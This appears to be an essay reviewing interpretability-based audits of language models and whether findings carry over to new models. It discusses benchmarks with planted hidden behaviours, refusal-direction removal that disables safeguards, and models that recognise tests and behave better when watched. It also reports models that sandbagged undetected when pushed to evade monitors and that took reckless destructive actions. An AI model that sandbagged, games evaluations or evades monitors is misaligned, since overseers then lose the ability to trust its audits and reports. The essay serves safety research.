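| 5% | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, the tool is equally likely to raise an alarm on a harmless model and a bad one, so the audit gives no evidence about which kind the model is. But the audit report would look the same as in the first row, because in both cases the auditor ran a tool and found nothing.

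An auditor who uses a tool on a new kind of model usually doesn't know which row applies. Suppose the tool catches 90% of cases if the model represents the behaviour in the expected way and 5% if it doesn't, and the two possibilities are equally likely. The tool then catches 47.5% of cases on average, and a clean result leaves a 5.8% probability that the model has the behaviour. Running the tool on more prompts won't fix this if it measures the wrong thing.

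A second tool helps only if it fails in different cases from the first. If two tools each catch half the cases independently and both find nothing, the probability falls to 3%. If they always agree, the probability stays at 5.5%. Two probes built from the same instructed examples could easily fail in the same cases.

### Audits of models with planted behaviours

To measure how many cases a tool catches, researchers need models whose hidden behaviours they already know, so they usually plant the behaviours themselves. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue *reward hacking*, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores its answers, and to conceal this objective. Four teams looked for the objective without being told what it was, and three found it. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran an auditing game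 about sandbagging and found that *black-box* access, which covers only a model's inputs and outputs, was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (*AuditBench*, 2026) therefore replaced the people with an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for it to investigate. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or claiming that code is a complete solution when it works only on the test cases.

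They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on chats that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, either mildly, using examples of answers that reveal nothing, or more strongly, by also penalising confessions. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It then submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any matched the planted behaviour. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

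| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with help | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with help | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with help | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. In text completion, the target continues a raw text with no chat formatting. In user sampling, it writes the *user's* next message. In prefilling, the agent supplies the first words of the target's answer. A second language model helps by writing many varied prompts for the tool. Without this help, the three tools did no better than chat.

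Sheshadri and colleagues also tested five *white-box* tools, which use the target's activations: two kinds of steering vector, a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens, and an activation oracle (a language model that describes another model's activations in words). How much the tools helped depended on how the target was trained.

| Behaviour planted with | Training against confession | White-box tools compared with chat alone | Text completion with help |
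|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Mild | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% | 86.6% |
| Documents | Strong | Down 3.5 points | 82.6% |
| Chats | Mild | Almost unchanged, at about 34% | Modest gain over chat |
| Chats | Strong | Down 3.8 points | At most 2.1 points above chat |

Honesty steering pulls down the white-box averages. On the easiest targets, in the first row, it scored 11 points below chat, so the other four white-box tools must have averaged about 51%. Models steered towards honesty often reported misbehaviour they didn't have, and the agent then followed false leads.

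All the targets have the same architecture and started from the same weights, so the large differences between rows come from the extra training alone. Good results on one kind of target therefore don't guarantee good results on another version of the same model, let alone on a new model. Part of the problem may be tuning, since Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the models, all with the milder training against confession. The white-box tools made the agent worse on models with the stronger kind. The auditor of a new frontier model doesn't know which row's targets the new model resembles, if any.

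With the invented 10% prior and 5% false-alarm rate, a clean result from a tool that catches 86.6% of cases lowers the probability that the model has the behaviour to 1.5%. On the hardest targets, in the last row, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and a clean result at that rate lowers the probability only to 8.3%. AuditBench can't be used to measure a real false-alarm rate, because every target in it has a planted behaviour.

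One of the behaviours shows why a white-box tool can succeed. A group of models was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. On the easiest version, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. The sparse autoencoder raised that to 8, and the activation oracle raised it to 14. The autoencoder returned features about AI governance and criticism of regulation, which gave the agent a topic to ask about. The accuracy of the feature labels didn't matter much, because the agent then confirmed the behaviour by asking.

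Another group of models gave only positive feedback to users from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the white-box tools helped find this behaviour. The sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the oracle read activations on 50 general-purpose prompts, which probably never triggered it. User sampling found it in 15 of 16 runs on one of the two versions with milder training and 14 of 16 on the other, because the target wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. A tool that can detect a behaviour may still miss it if the auditor's prompts don't trigger it.

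The agent also sometimes failed to use good evidence. In models that tailored code to the test cases, the autoencoder returned features about the format of programming problems, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore measured how well a tool and its user perform together. Their agent runs on a small model, and they expect more capable agents may need less help.

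*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, a 2025 paper by Minder, Dumas and colleagues, shows that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, interpretable part of its representations. Planted behaviours may therefore be easier to find than ones that emerge in ordinary training, which is a reason to expect worse results in practice.

A second benchmark suggests that black-box audits mostly find biases that models state openly, so white-box tools would have to find the rest. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted race, gender and age biases in models that answer clinical questions, then set an auditing agent to find them. Race was the easiest to detect and age the hardest. The agent's success with black-box tools had a correlation of 0.79 with how often a model openly used the bias in its written reasoning.

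### How developers use internal evidence

When preparing the 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report published with the model, Anthropic experimented with white-box methods including activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features. It also used natural language autoencoders, in which one language model describes an activation in words and another rebuilds the activation from the description. This method revealed cases where Opus 4.6 internally treated a situation as a test without mentioning it, according to Noqta's *Anthropic Translates Claude's Thoughts Into Plain English With Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

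Auditors mostly rebuild these tools for each model. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the work on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a sparse autoencoder trained on a snapshot of that model, about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Its features include "avoiding suspicion" and "strategic manipulation". Both parts of a natural language autoencoder start as copies of the model under study, and an attribution graph needs transcoders trained on that model. The method carries over from one model to the next, as does the list of things to look for, such as deception and awareness of being tested. Some reuse remains if the released model differs from the snapshot, because the features must still work after the rest of the training.

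The published examples are mostly positive results, which depend least on evidence from other models. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that internal evidence indicated the model was aware that these actions were transgressive. Behavioural tests had already revealed the actions, so the internal evidence was needed only to explain them.

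Anthropic turned the method into a score for Mythos 5.2, released in November. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from the behavioural audit, and a judge rates from 1 to 10 how strongly the internal readouts connect awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

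Comparing these percentages assumes that the method works equally well in all four models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true rate is 54% in both Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5, but the tools catch 80% of cases in one and 60% in the other. The scores would then be 43% and 32%, even though the models were equally aware. Some independent evidence supports a real increase. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested.

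cheema has a different objection, which is that the card gives little idea of how this awareness *changes* the model's behaviour, or by how much. An auditor could estimate that inside the model by suppressing the representation of being tested and repeating the audit. Anthropic did something like this with Opus 4.7 in April, and deceptive behaviour increased. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a clean behavioural audit is worth less, and internal evidence can show that this is happening even if it can't show that the model is safe.

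Anthropic's overall judgement depends on a negative claim. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 puts the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low" and refers to the company's August *Risk Report* (2026) for the argument. One of that report's main claims is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is very unlikely. Four arguments support this claim: experience with earlier Anthropic models, experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the way these models were trained, and the results of the alignment assessment. The first two carry conclusions over from other models. The fourth is a negative result, so its value depends on how much the assessment would have caught.

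Conclusions about earlier models can also change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, compared the model with Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose "very low" alignment risk, and found no new concerning properties. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that the company had raised its assessment to "low" because of incidents in cybersecurity tests. If auditors missed a problem in an older model, comparing a new model with it can miss the same problem.

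OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra presents evidence from behavioural tests and from monitoring the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers, but none from activations. In one test, a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. However, it was also better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to write incriminating things there. When OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors, it could sandbag (deliberately underperform) without being detected.

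OpenAI therefore considers a clean chain of thought weaker evidence for Astra than for its predecessor, and concludes that auditing needs techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, similarly writes in a post quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that auditing is getting really hard and will need new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability.

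### The extrapolator's circle

Biologists have long had to learn about one system by studying another. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* discusses the philosopher Daniel Steel's 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*, which begins with cases like testing on rats whether a substance causes cancer in humans. The easiest policy, which Steel calls *simple induction*, is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. But the less we know about the two systems, the fewer reasons for doubt we have, so ignorance makes extrapolation look safer.

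A better policy would be to carry over a result only when the same mechanism operates in both systems. But to establish that, we seem to need to know the target's mechanism in detail, and if we did, we wouldn't need the result from the other system. Steel calls this the *extrapolator's circle*. The philosophers Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks had raised this difficulty in the 1990s when they criticized animal research.

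Steel replies that we don't have to know the target's whole mechanism. We can trace the process step by step in the system we understand, work out where the target is likely to differ in ways that matter, and compare the two at those points. He calls this *comparative process tracing*. Comparing late steps works best, if any earlier difference that matters would also show up there.

His main example is aflatoxins, poisons that cause liver cancer in rats but were not found to do so in mice. People exposed to them get cancer more often, but a controlled trial would be unethical, so researchers had to decide which animal was the better guide. They compared how each species processes the poison. The first phase was similar in all three, but in the second, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Human cells in the laboratory also showed the same type of mutation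 as living rats. Researchers could therefore conclude that the rat was the better model without tracing the whole path from poison to tumour in humans.

The circle exists for much of what auditors do, but it does no harm because auditors, unlike toxicologists, can run almost any experiment on the target, as long as they can see its activations. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with the access needed to translate a refusal direction from another model can also find the direction in the target directly. In that case, the auditor doesn't need to know anything about the other model and loses nothing by ignoring it.

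This circularity is a problem when the auditor lacks examples. Finding a native direction for unprompted deception would require cases in which the new model really deceived someone, and an auditor who had those would already have the answer to the audit. A direction from an older model, in which researchers had confirmed such cases, would be most valuable here, but nobody can compute its recovery without a native direction to compare it with.

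Steel's approach partly solves this problem. Suppose researchers have traced deception in an older model through three steps: the model represents that the user can't check a claim, represents that the claim is false, and states it anyway. An auditor can't ask the new model for real deception, but can look for the first two steps using harmless texts, such as trivia with true and false answers. If the new model has no usable direction for falsehood, or if steering with that direction has no effect, the older finding shouldn't carry over. If both steps match, the finding is somewhat more likely to carry over.

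In the earlier example, the tool was equally likely to catch 90% of cases or only 5%. If such comparisons raised the chance of the higher catch rate from 50% to 80%, the probability of a hidden behaviour after a clean result would fall from 5.8% to about 3%. That is still more than twice the 1.2% that the auditor could claim if the mechanism were known to match.

Three things make the approach weaker for language models than for aflatoxins:

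- Biochemists knew that species often differ in how they process poisons, so they knew where to look. Interpretability researchers have no comparable list. Da Silva and colleagues couldn't link the failures of steering methods to any design choice they examined.
- Late steps may conceal earlier differences, as when two models respond alike to refusal steering but refuse different requests.
- Many people had already eaten aflatoxins, so researchers had data on the outcome in humans. An auditor often wants to predict something that the model has not yet done, or that nobody has noticed.

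Auditors, unlike toxicologists, can take a copy of the new model, plant a hidden behaviour in it and check whether their tools find it. This estimates how much the tools catch in the new model itself, without relying on any older model, and auditors can repeat it for several behaviours and several kinds of training. They still have to assume that the planted behaviour resembles one that might have arisen by itself. Even so, the test would distinguish a tool that catches almost nothing in the new model from one that at least catches the planted cases.

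### Who can look inside the model

All this assumes that the auditor has access to the model's internals, but outside auditors often don't. Most commercial models are available only through an interface that takes and returns text. As Armstrong and colleagues note, such models don't provide the activations that translation requires. Rebuilding a tool from scratch requires them too. However well researchers understand the source model, translation doesn't help an auditor who can't access the target's activations.

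Different parts of an audit need different kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Ask questions and run behavioural tests |
| Control over the raw prompt | Also use prefilling, text completion and user sampling |
| Reading activations | Also build probes and sparse autoencoders, and fit maps from other models |
| Changing activations | Also steer, and remove a direction to test its effect |
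| Training a copy | Also plant behaviours to measure what the tools catch |

An auditor without access to activations would have lost little on AuditBench, because the best tools were black-box. But text completion and user sampling require control over the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's, and an ordinary chat interface adds these automatically. A developer could therefore improve outside audits by allowing raw prompts, without revealing any activations. The failure of black-box access in the sandbagging game suggests that this would not be enough for every audit.

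Developers have a reason to be careful with deeper access, because the access that lets an auditor test a direction also lets someone disable a safeguard. When Armstrong and colleagues removed a translated refusal direction from their target models, a safety classifier flagged 33% to 54% of the responses to harmful prompts as unsafe, depending on the map, compared with 6% to 8% without the intervention. Reading activations carries less of this risk than changing them. It is enough for probes, but not for the causal checks that make a positive result convincing.

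Outside testers may not be able to look inside a model before its release. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design all tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before it came out, Help Net Security reports, but such testing can be entirely behavioural. As a compromise, auditors could send the developer instructions, including the texts and the scoring rule, and the developer could run the method and return the results. A method can be shared like this because it doesn't depend on the model's coordinates. The auditors would have to trust the developer to run it correctly, but they could test this by asking for results on several unlabelled copies of the model, some with planted behaviours chosen by a third party.

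## Does interpretability knowledge accumulate if only the methods carry over?

Auditors can share a method as a set of instructions. But if only those instructions carry over, researchers may have to start again with every new model and learn little from the old ones.

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals. Applied to a series of models, that definition suggests two tests of whether knowledge accumulates:

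1. Work on earlier models makes the next one cheaper to understand.
2. Work on earlier models allows predictions about an unexamined model that beat a sensible baseline.

The second test needs a baseline because some predictions are easy to get right. In the experiments by Armstrong and colleagues, refusal steering worked in ten of 11 models, so someone who always predicted success would have been right ten times without knowing anything about how refusal works. Failure was likely in the other model, Mistral-7B, because it rarely refuses harmful requests. Knowledge of mechanisms should therefore have to predict better than a sensible baseline, which is to expect the new model to resemble earlier ones after allowing for its visible behaviour and published design.

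### Is the next model cheaper to understand?

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) suggests that universal circuits would greatly reduce the work of analysing new models, but says it is unclear whether circuits generalise that far. Clear evidence that findings from one model reduce the work of analysing another is hard to find. The closest result comes from Chen and colleagues, who measured a saving in training when they initialised a larger Pythia model's sparse autoencoder from a translated copy of a smaller model's.

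The saving of 30% to 50% accounts for the compute used to fit the map between the models, but for small dictionaries, fitting the map takes more compute than it saves. The calculation leaves out the compute used to record activations, although fitting a map requires recordings from both models. The two models belong to one family and were trained on the same data, so the saving could be smaller for a new model from another developer.

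Training new features takes computation, and then someone has to work out what the features mean. Features that started from the copy moved less during training than features that started from random values, so many old labels might still fit. Reusing those labels could save more work than the reduced computation does. But Chen and colleagues also found that features for meaning and features for the structure of text transfer noticeably differently, so someone would have to check the labels.

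A direct test would be to give two teams the same new model, let only one team use findings from earlier models, and compare how long each takes to answer the same questions. AuditBench has most of what this test needs, since its target models have known hidden behaviours, but its experiments varied the agent's tools and not its access to earlier findings.

### Can earlier work predict what is in the next model?

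Induction heads are the best place to look for successful predictions, because they recur so reliably. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, tried to work out from a model's training settings when these heads would form. They varied the batch size $B$ (the number of passages the model reads before each update of its weights) and the context size $C$ (the number of tokens in each passage). Then they recorded when the prefix-matching score, the test that Olsson and colleagues had introduced, began to rise. The number of updates before that point roughly followed

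$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}} .$$

Multiplying the number of updates by $BC$ gives the number of tokens. With a batch of 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, induction heads should start to form after about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With Pythia's batches of 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, they should start to form after about 390 updates, or 820 million tokens. The formula fitted models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and the number of parameters made no significant difference.

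Trott found that previous-token heads emerge after about 2 billion tokens in Pythia models of four sizes, but all four were trained with the same number of tokens per update. If previous-token heads depend on the training settings, as induction heads do, the 2-billion figure is specific to Pythia's settings.

Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and observed numbers of tokens, but a cruder rule could also produce a high correlation. The rule that induction heads always form after the same number of updates also predicts more tokens for larger batches and longer contexts. If the formula were exactly right, and batch and context size varied equally and independently on a log scale, the logarithms of the cruder rule's predictions and of the true token counts would still have a correlation of 0.97. Yet the cruder rule would be badly wrong about at least one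 of the two examples above, because they differ sevenfold in their number of updates. Showing that the formula beats this rule would require comparing the size of their errors. A strict test would also fix the formula's constants before looking at any of the models it is meant to predict.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) also reports that longer contexts make induction heads emerge more slowly. This agrees with the formula if we measure time in tokens, but not if we measure it in updates.

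An auditor rarely needs to know when a familiar component forms during training, because the auditor gets the finished model. It is more useful to predict which concepts will respond to steering. Scores for how well concepts line up with a Gemma model's output stage predicted this in two other models much better than chance. A harder baseline would be to steer the Gemma model and assume that the same concepts will respond best in the other models. If this worked equally well, the scores would add nothing to the track record.

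### Is general theory what lasts?

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that a general understanding of how neural networks work will not go out of date, even though findings about particular models will. He wants researchers to aim to understand neural networks fully. The post gives his personal opinion.

His first reason is that you often can't tell from behaviour which of several explanations is right, for example whether a model is scheming. He compares behavioural tests to debugging a program with print statements, where each experiment provides only a little information, and understanding the mechanism to using a proper debugger, which can reveal many wrong assumptions at once.

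The second reason is that Gao expects artificial general intelligence to look very different from current systems, so he prefers knowledge that applies beyond them. Someone who gets software running by changing settings, without knowing why the fix works, can't tell when it will break again. Developers who know why a safety technique works can better predict which changes to a model would make it fail.

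Gao's evidence of progress comes from models that his team trained to have sparse connections. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to describe how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects. In the sparse models, researchers can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with half a dozen channels and neurons. But these are new models designed to be easy to interpret, so the result doesn't show that the same is possible for existing ones. Gao expects that if researchers had an interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, they would learn a lot about how to make one at the level of GPT-2, but nobody can check this until the first model exists.

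A commenter on the post objects that full understanding is unattainable because a capable model contains much of the world's detail, which is more than any person can hold in mind. Asking one question at a time doesn't help, because a complete answer requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it. Weaker, heuristic arguments face the problem of *self-repair*, where other components compensate for one that a researcher has disabled. The commenter also doubts that a project should still be called ambitious if its researchers settle for such arguments.

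Another commenter replies that the less ambitious methods can achieve only so much. If developers use an internal signal of deception to decide what to change in training, they may end up with a model that deceives without producing the signal. A deeper understanding might let them correct the cause of the deception. This commenter thinks reaching that understanding could take ten years, perhaps with AI doing much of the work.

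The objection counts more strongly against complete understanding than against lasting knowledge. The account of induction heads explains only a small part of any model, yet it has remained useful since 2021. A more direct problem is that a circuit may not generalise even within one model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) divided four tasks into 32 variants and found that circuits discovered on one variant often failed on another variant of the same task. On the indirect-object task, all three models tested had pairs of variants where neither variant's circuit explained the model's behaviour on the other variant. The circuits in these pairs had a median overlap of 0.45 among their most important connections, compared with about 0.55 for other pairs. Researchers who predict that a new model will have the indirect-object circuit would therefore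 have to specify which sentences the prediction covers.

Trott instead wants a theory that links the design properties of models, such as their architecture and training data, to the mechanisms they develop. A sign of progress would be a family tree of models from which researchers could clearly predict which pairs share which mechanisms. The induction-head formula is a small example, because it links two training settings to when one mechanism forms. But Da Silva and colleagues found no such link for the failures of steering methods. To find any useful links for complex behaviour, researchers will probably need models that differ in one design choice at a time, which few outside the large companies can afford to train.

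### Are reliable methods enough?

Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind argue for nearly the opposite emphasis in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published a few days before Gao's post. Their team has given up on fully reverse-engineering networks and now picks problems that matter for the safety of future systems. It measures progress on *proxy tasks*, such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model.

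In their view, most of interpretability's contributions to safety are methodological. Insights into a model that is far from future systems are mostly useful for showing which methods work. Their example is a project that found features for whether a model recognises a person or thing. They think the project mattered more as evidence that sparse autoencoders can discover something unexpected than for what it revealed about models making up answers.

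Their main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because it had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers built a vector for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple vector, despite years of work on them. Google DeepMind also mentions that researchers using such a test have to rule out another explanation, which is that the vector itself might contain concepts related to misbehaviour.

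The audit is a good example of knowledge accumulating as method. Steering existed before Sonnet 4.5, and the auditors could use it without first mapping the model's circuits. Anthropic later did something similar on Opus 4.7. Earlier research on steering very plausibly reduced the work needed for both audits, but that reduction hasn't been measured.

Gao's comparison with software settings is the most serious objection to relying on methods alone. A method that has worked on ten models may fail on the eleventh, and nobody could predict the failure without knowing why the method had worked. A comment on Google DeepMind's post gives prefilling as an example. The technique may work on current models partly because they don't guard against it. If so, its past success will be a poor guide to whether it works on more capable models.

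Google DeepMind's answer is to keep testing methods on the most realistic proxies available and to look for ways a proxy could mislead. For instance, a lie detector that catches only open admissions would do well on a poor benchmark but miss strategic deception. This approach helps with failures that researchers can imagine and reproduce, but it offers less protection against a change that first appears in the model under audit.

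In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh worries that if the field keeps whatever beat a baseline, it may not keep the work that led to understanding. The Google DeepMind team partly anticipates this by allowing a proxy task to be a prediction. For example, someone who claims that one direction controls refusal can predict that removing it will stop the model from refusing, then check. If the field valued such predictions, especially about models nobody had yet examined, it would select for understanding as well as performance.

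There may also be discoveries that pragmatic researchers would never look for. David Bau, who leads an interpretability laboratory, responded to the post in a workshop talk. *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) argues that the field should leave room for research without an immediate use. It gives the example of the glassmakers of Venice, who had perfected glass for spectacles by about 1600. In 1609 Galileo used the same glass to build a telescope, with which he discovered the moons of Jupiter.

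Galileo's telescope shows how a craft developed for one purpose can lead to knowledge that its makers weren't looking for. But astronomers can still study the moons Galileo saw around Jupiter, while companies replace language models every few months. The comparison works best for questions that don't depend on one model, such as what thinking is, and these are the questions Bau has in mind.

Google DeepMind concedes that undirected research may produce the most important insights and says that part of the field should pursue it, but thinks researchers already do too much of it relative to its value because they enjoy it. The two camps disagree less about transfer than their titles suggest, since the team also acknowledges that much of the field's work "doesn't transfer well" and suggests prioritizing topics that have stayed relevant for years and across architectures. One such topic is *superposition*,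 the way networks represent more features than they have dimensions.

### Would one understood model be enough?

In online discussions, some researchers have put forward a third view, that findings don't need to transfer very far. This view has two versions.

One argument is that the first language model will be the hardest to understand. Nobody knows how to write an ordinary program that produces fluent English, or fully understands how even GPT-2 does it. Once researchers understand one such model, the second should be much easier. If so, it doesn't matter much whether a method works on only one architecture, as long as it lets researchers understand the first model.

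One worry is that the first dangerous systems may not be language models of the current kind, in which case researchers would have understood the wrong kind of system. Supporters reply that different architectures trained on the same data seem to learn similar algorithms to some extent. But the experiments on Mamba didn't compare algorithms, and even GPT-2 and Pythia, both transformers, seem to use different circuits to identify indirect objects.

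The second version is about safety more than science. People need to understand only one model with the abilities of GPT-4, and they need a good enough argument for using that one.

Understanding one model and continuing to use it would make accumulation almost unnecessary at a given level of ability. But developers would have to choose that model over rivals that may be cheaper or better. They would also have to stop training it, or show that further training leaves the analysis valid. In AuditBench, the same tools gave very different results on copies of one Llama model that had been given different extra training. Developers would also need to understand a new model at the next level of ability. If that takes years and new models are released every few months, the understood model will always be far behind, unless work on it makes the next one quicker to understand.

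### What researchers can reuse

Even if no circuit carried over, researchers would not approach a new model empty-handed.

| What they can reuse | Evidence that it helps | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast texts | One set of harmful and harmless prompts gave working refusal directions in ten of 11 models | The new model has to react to the texts |
| Known failure modes | After random directions did as well as Syed's translated ones, Armstrong and colleagues cited his result and used random controls | Nobody can easily count the mistakes this prevents |
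| Expectations about what recurs | Scores from a Gemma model predicted which concepts would respond to steering in two other models | The models were small and fairly similar |
| Maps between models | Chen and colleagues saved 30% to 50% of the computation for an autoencoder | Each map fits only one pair of models |

The evidence is best for contrast texts, because Armstrong and colleagues used them unchanged on many models and checked the results. Contrast texts are also the easiest to share.

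Researchers can take a long time to learn how a method fails. The team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and mostly measured how accurately they rebuilt activations. It thinks it would have progressed faster by testing them on tasks. In one such test, the team predicted that probes built from sparse features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The team concluded that autoencoders are good for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but that a purpose-built dataset is better when researchers know what they want to find. The first point fits the AuditBench model that was sceptical of AI regulation, where the autoencoder helped by suggesting a topic to ask about.

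Maps accumulate less well than they seem to, because a map from model A to model B is useless for model C. Eleven models form 110 ordered pairs, each needing its own map, and a twelfth model adds 22 more. Researchers could reduce the number by choosing one model as a hub and mapping every other model to and from it. Eleven models would then need 20 maps, and a twelfth would add only two. The shared dictionary that Ognev and colleagues built has a similar advantage. However, with a hub, a direction moving between two other models passes through two maps instead of one, so errors from both can add up.

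### If AI agents can redo the analysis

All of this assumes that analysing a new model takes a lot of human work, which may stop being true. Google DeepMind says agents can already carry out some investigations, and counts this among the field's successes. If agents could redo every analysis on every new model, it might not matter whether findings carry over.

The argument is sound as far as labour is concerned. Let $F$ be the cost of analysing a new model from scratch, $V$ the cost of checking whether an old finding holds in it, and $p$ the probability that it does. Checking first costs

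$$V+(1-p)F$$

on average, so it saves work only if $V<pF$. Suppose a fresh analysis takes 100 hours, a check takes 10, and half of old findings hold. Checking first then takes 60 hours on average and saves 40. If agents make both steps ten times faster, the saving falls to 4 hours. If they speed up only the fresh analysis, checking first takes 15 hours instead of 10, and the old finding is no longer worth checking.

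Trott considers this objection and gives two reasons why a theory of what generalises would still be valuable. First, it would let researchers say what makes two models similar, which is itself a measure of scientific progress. Second, if agents analysed large numbers of models, researchers would need terms for comparing the results to make sense of them. These are good reasons for a scientist, but they might not persuade an auditor under time pressure.

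Auditors need more than methods they can rerun on each new model, because they also have to know what to look for and which prompts to use. An agent can run a probe for sandbagging on every new model, but someone first has to think of looking for sandbagging. The white-box tools in AuditBench didn't help find a model's favouritism towards Anthropic's staff, and making them easier to run on the same prompts wouldn't have changed that.

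The other reason is that someone has to check the agents' work. The AuditBench agent followed up false confessions and sometimes ignored good evidence. Stronger agents will probably make fewer such mistakes, but those that remain may be harder to spot. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) warns that explanations written by models, including their chains of thought, don't reliably describe what happens inside the models, and calls for checks on the mechanism itself. Yogesh similarly notes that tools that put activations into words can invent the thoughts they are supposed to detect.

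Suppose agents can produce a result in an hour, but a person still needs 20 hours to check it. Nearly all the time then goes to checking, so anything from earlier models that speeds up checking becomes more valuable. Findings that recur across models can help. For example, if an agent reports that an ordinary large transformer has no induction heads, the agent has almost certainly made a mistake, and the repeated-sequence test can confirm this in minutes.

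Agents have presumably read about induction heads, though, and could describe the textbook circuit without finding it. A better check is to ask which heads perform the function in this model. Head numbers don't carry over between models, so the agent has to examine the model to answer.
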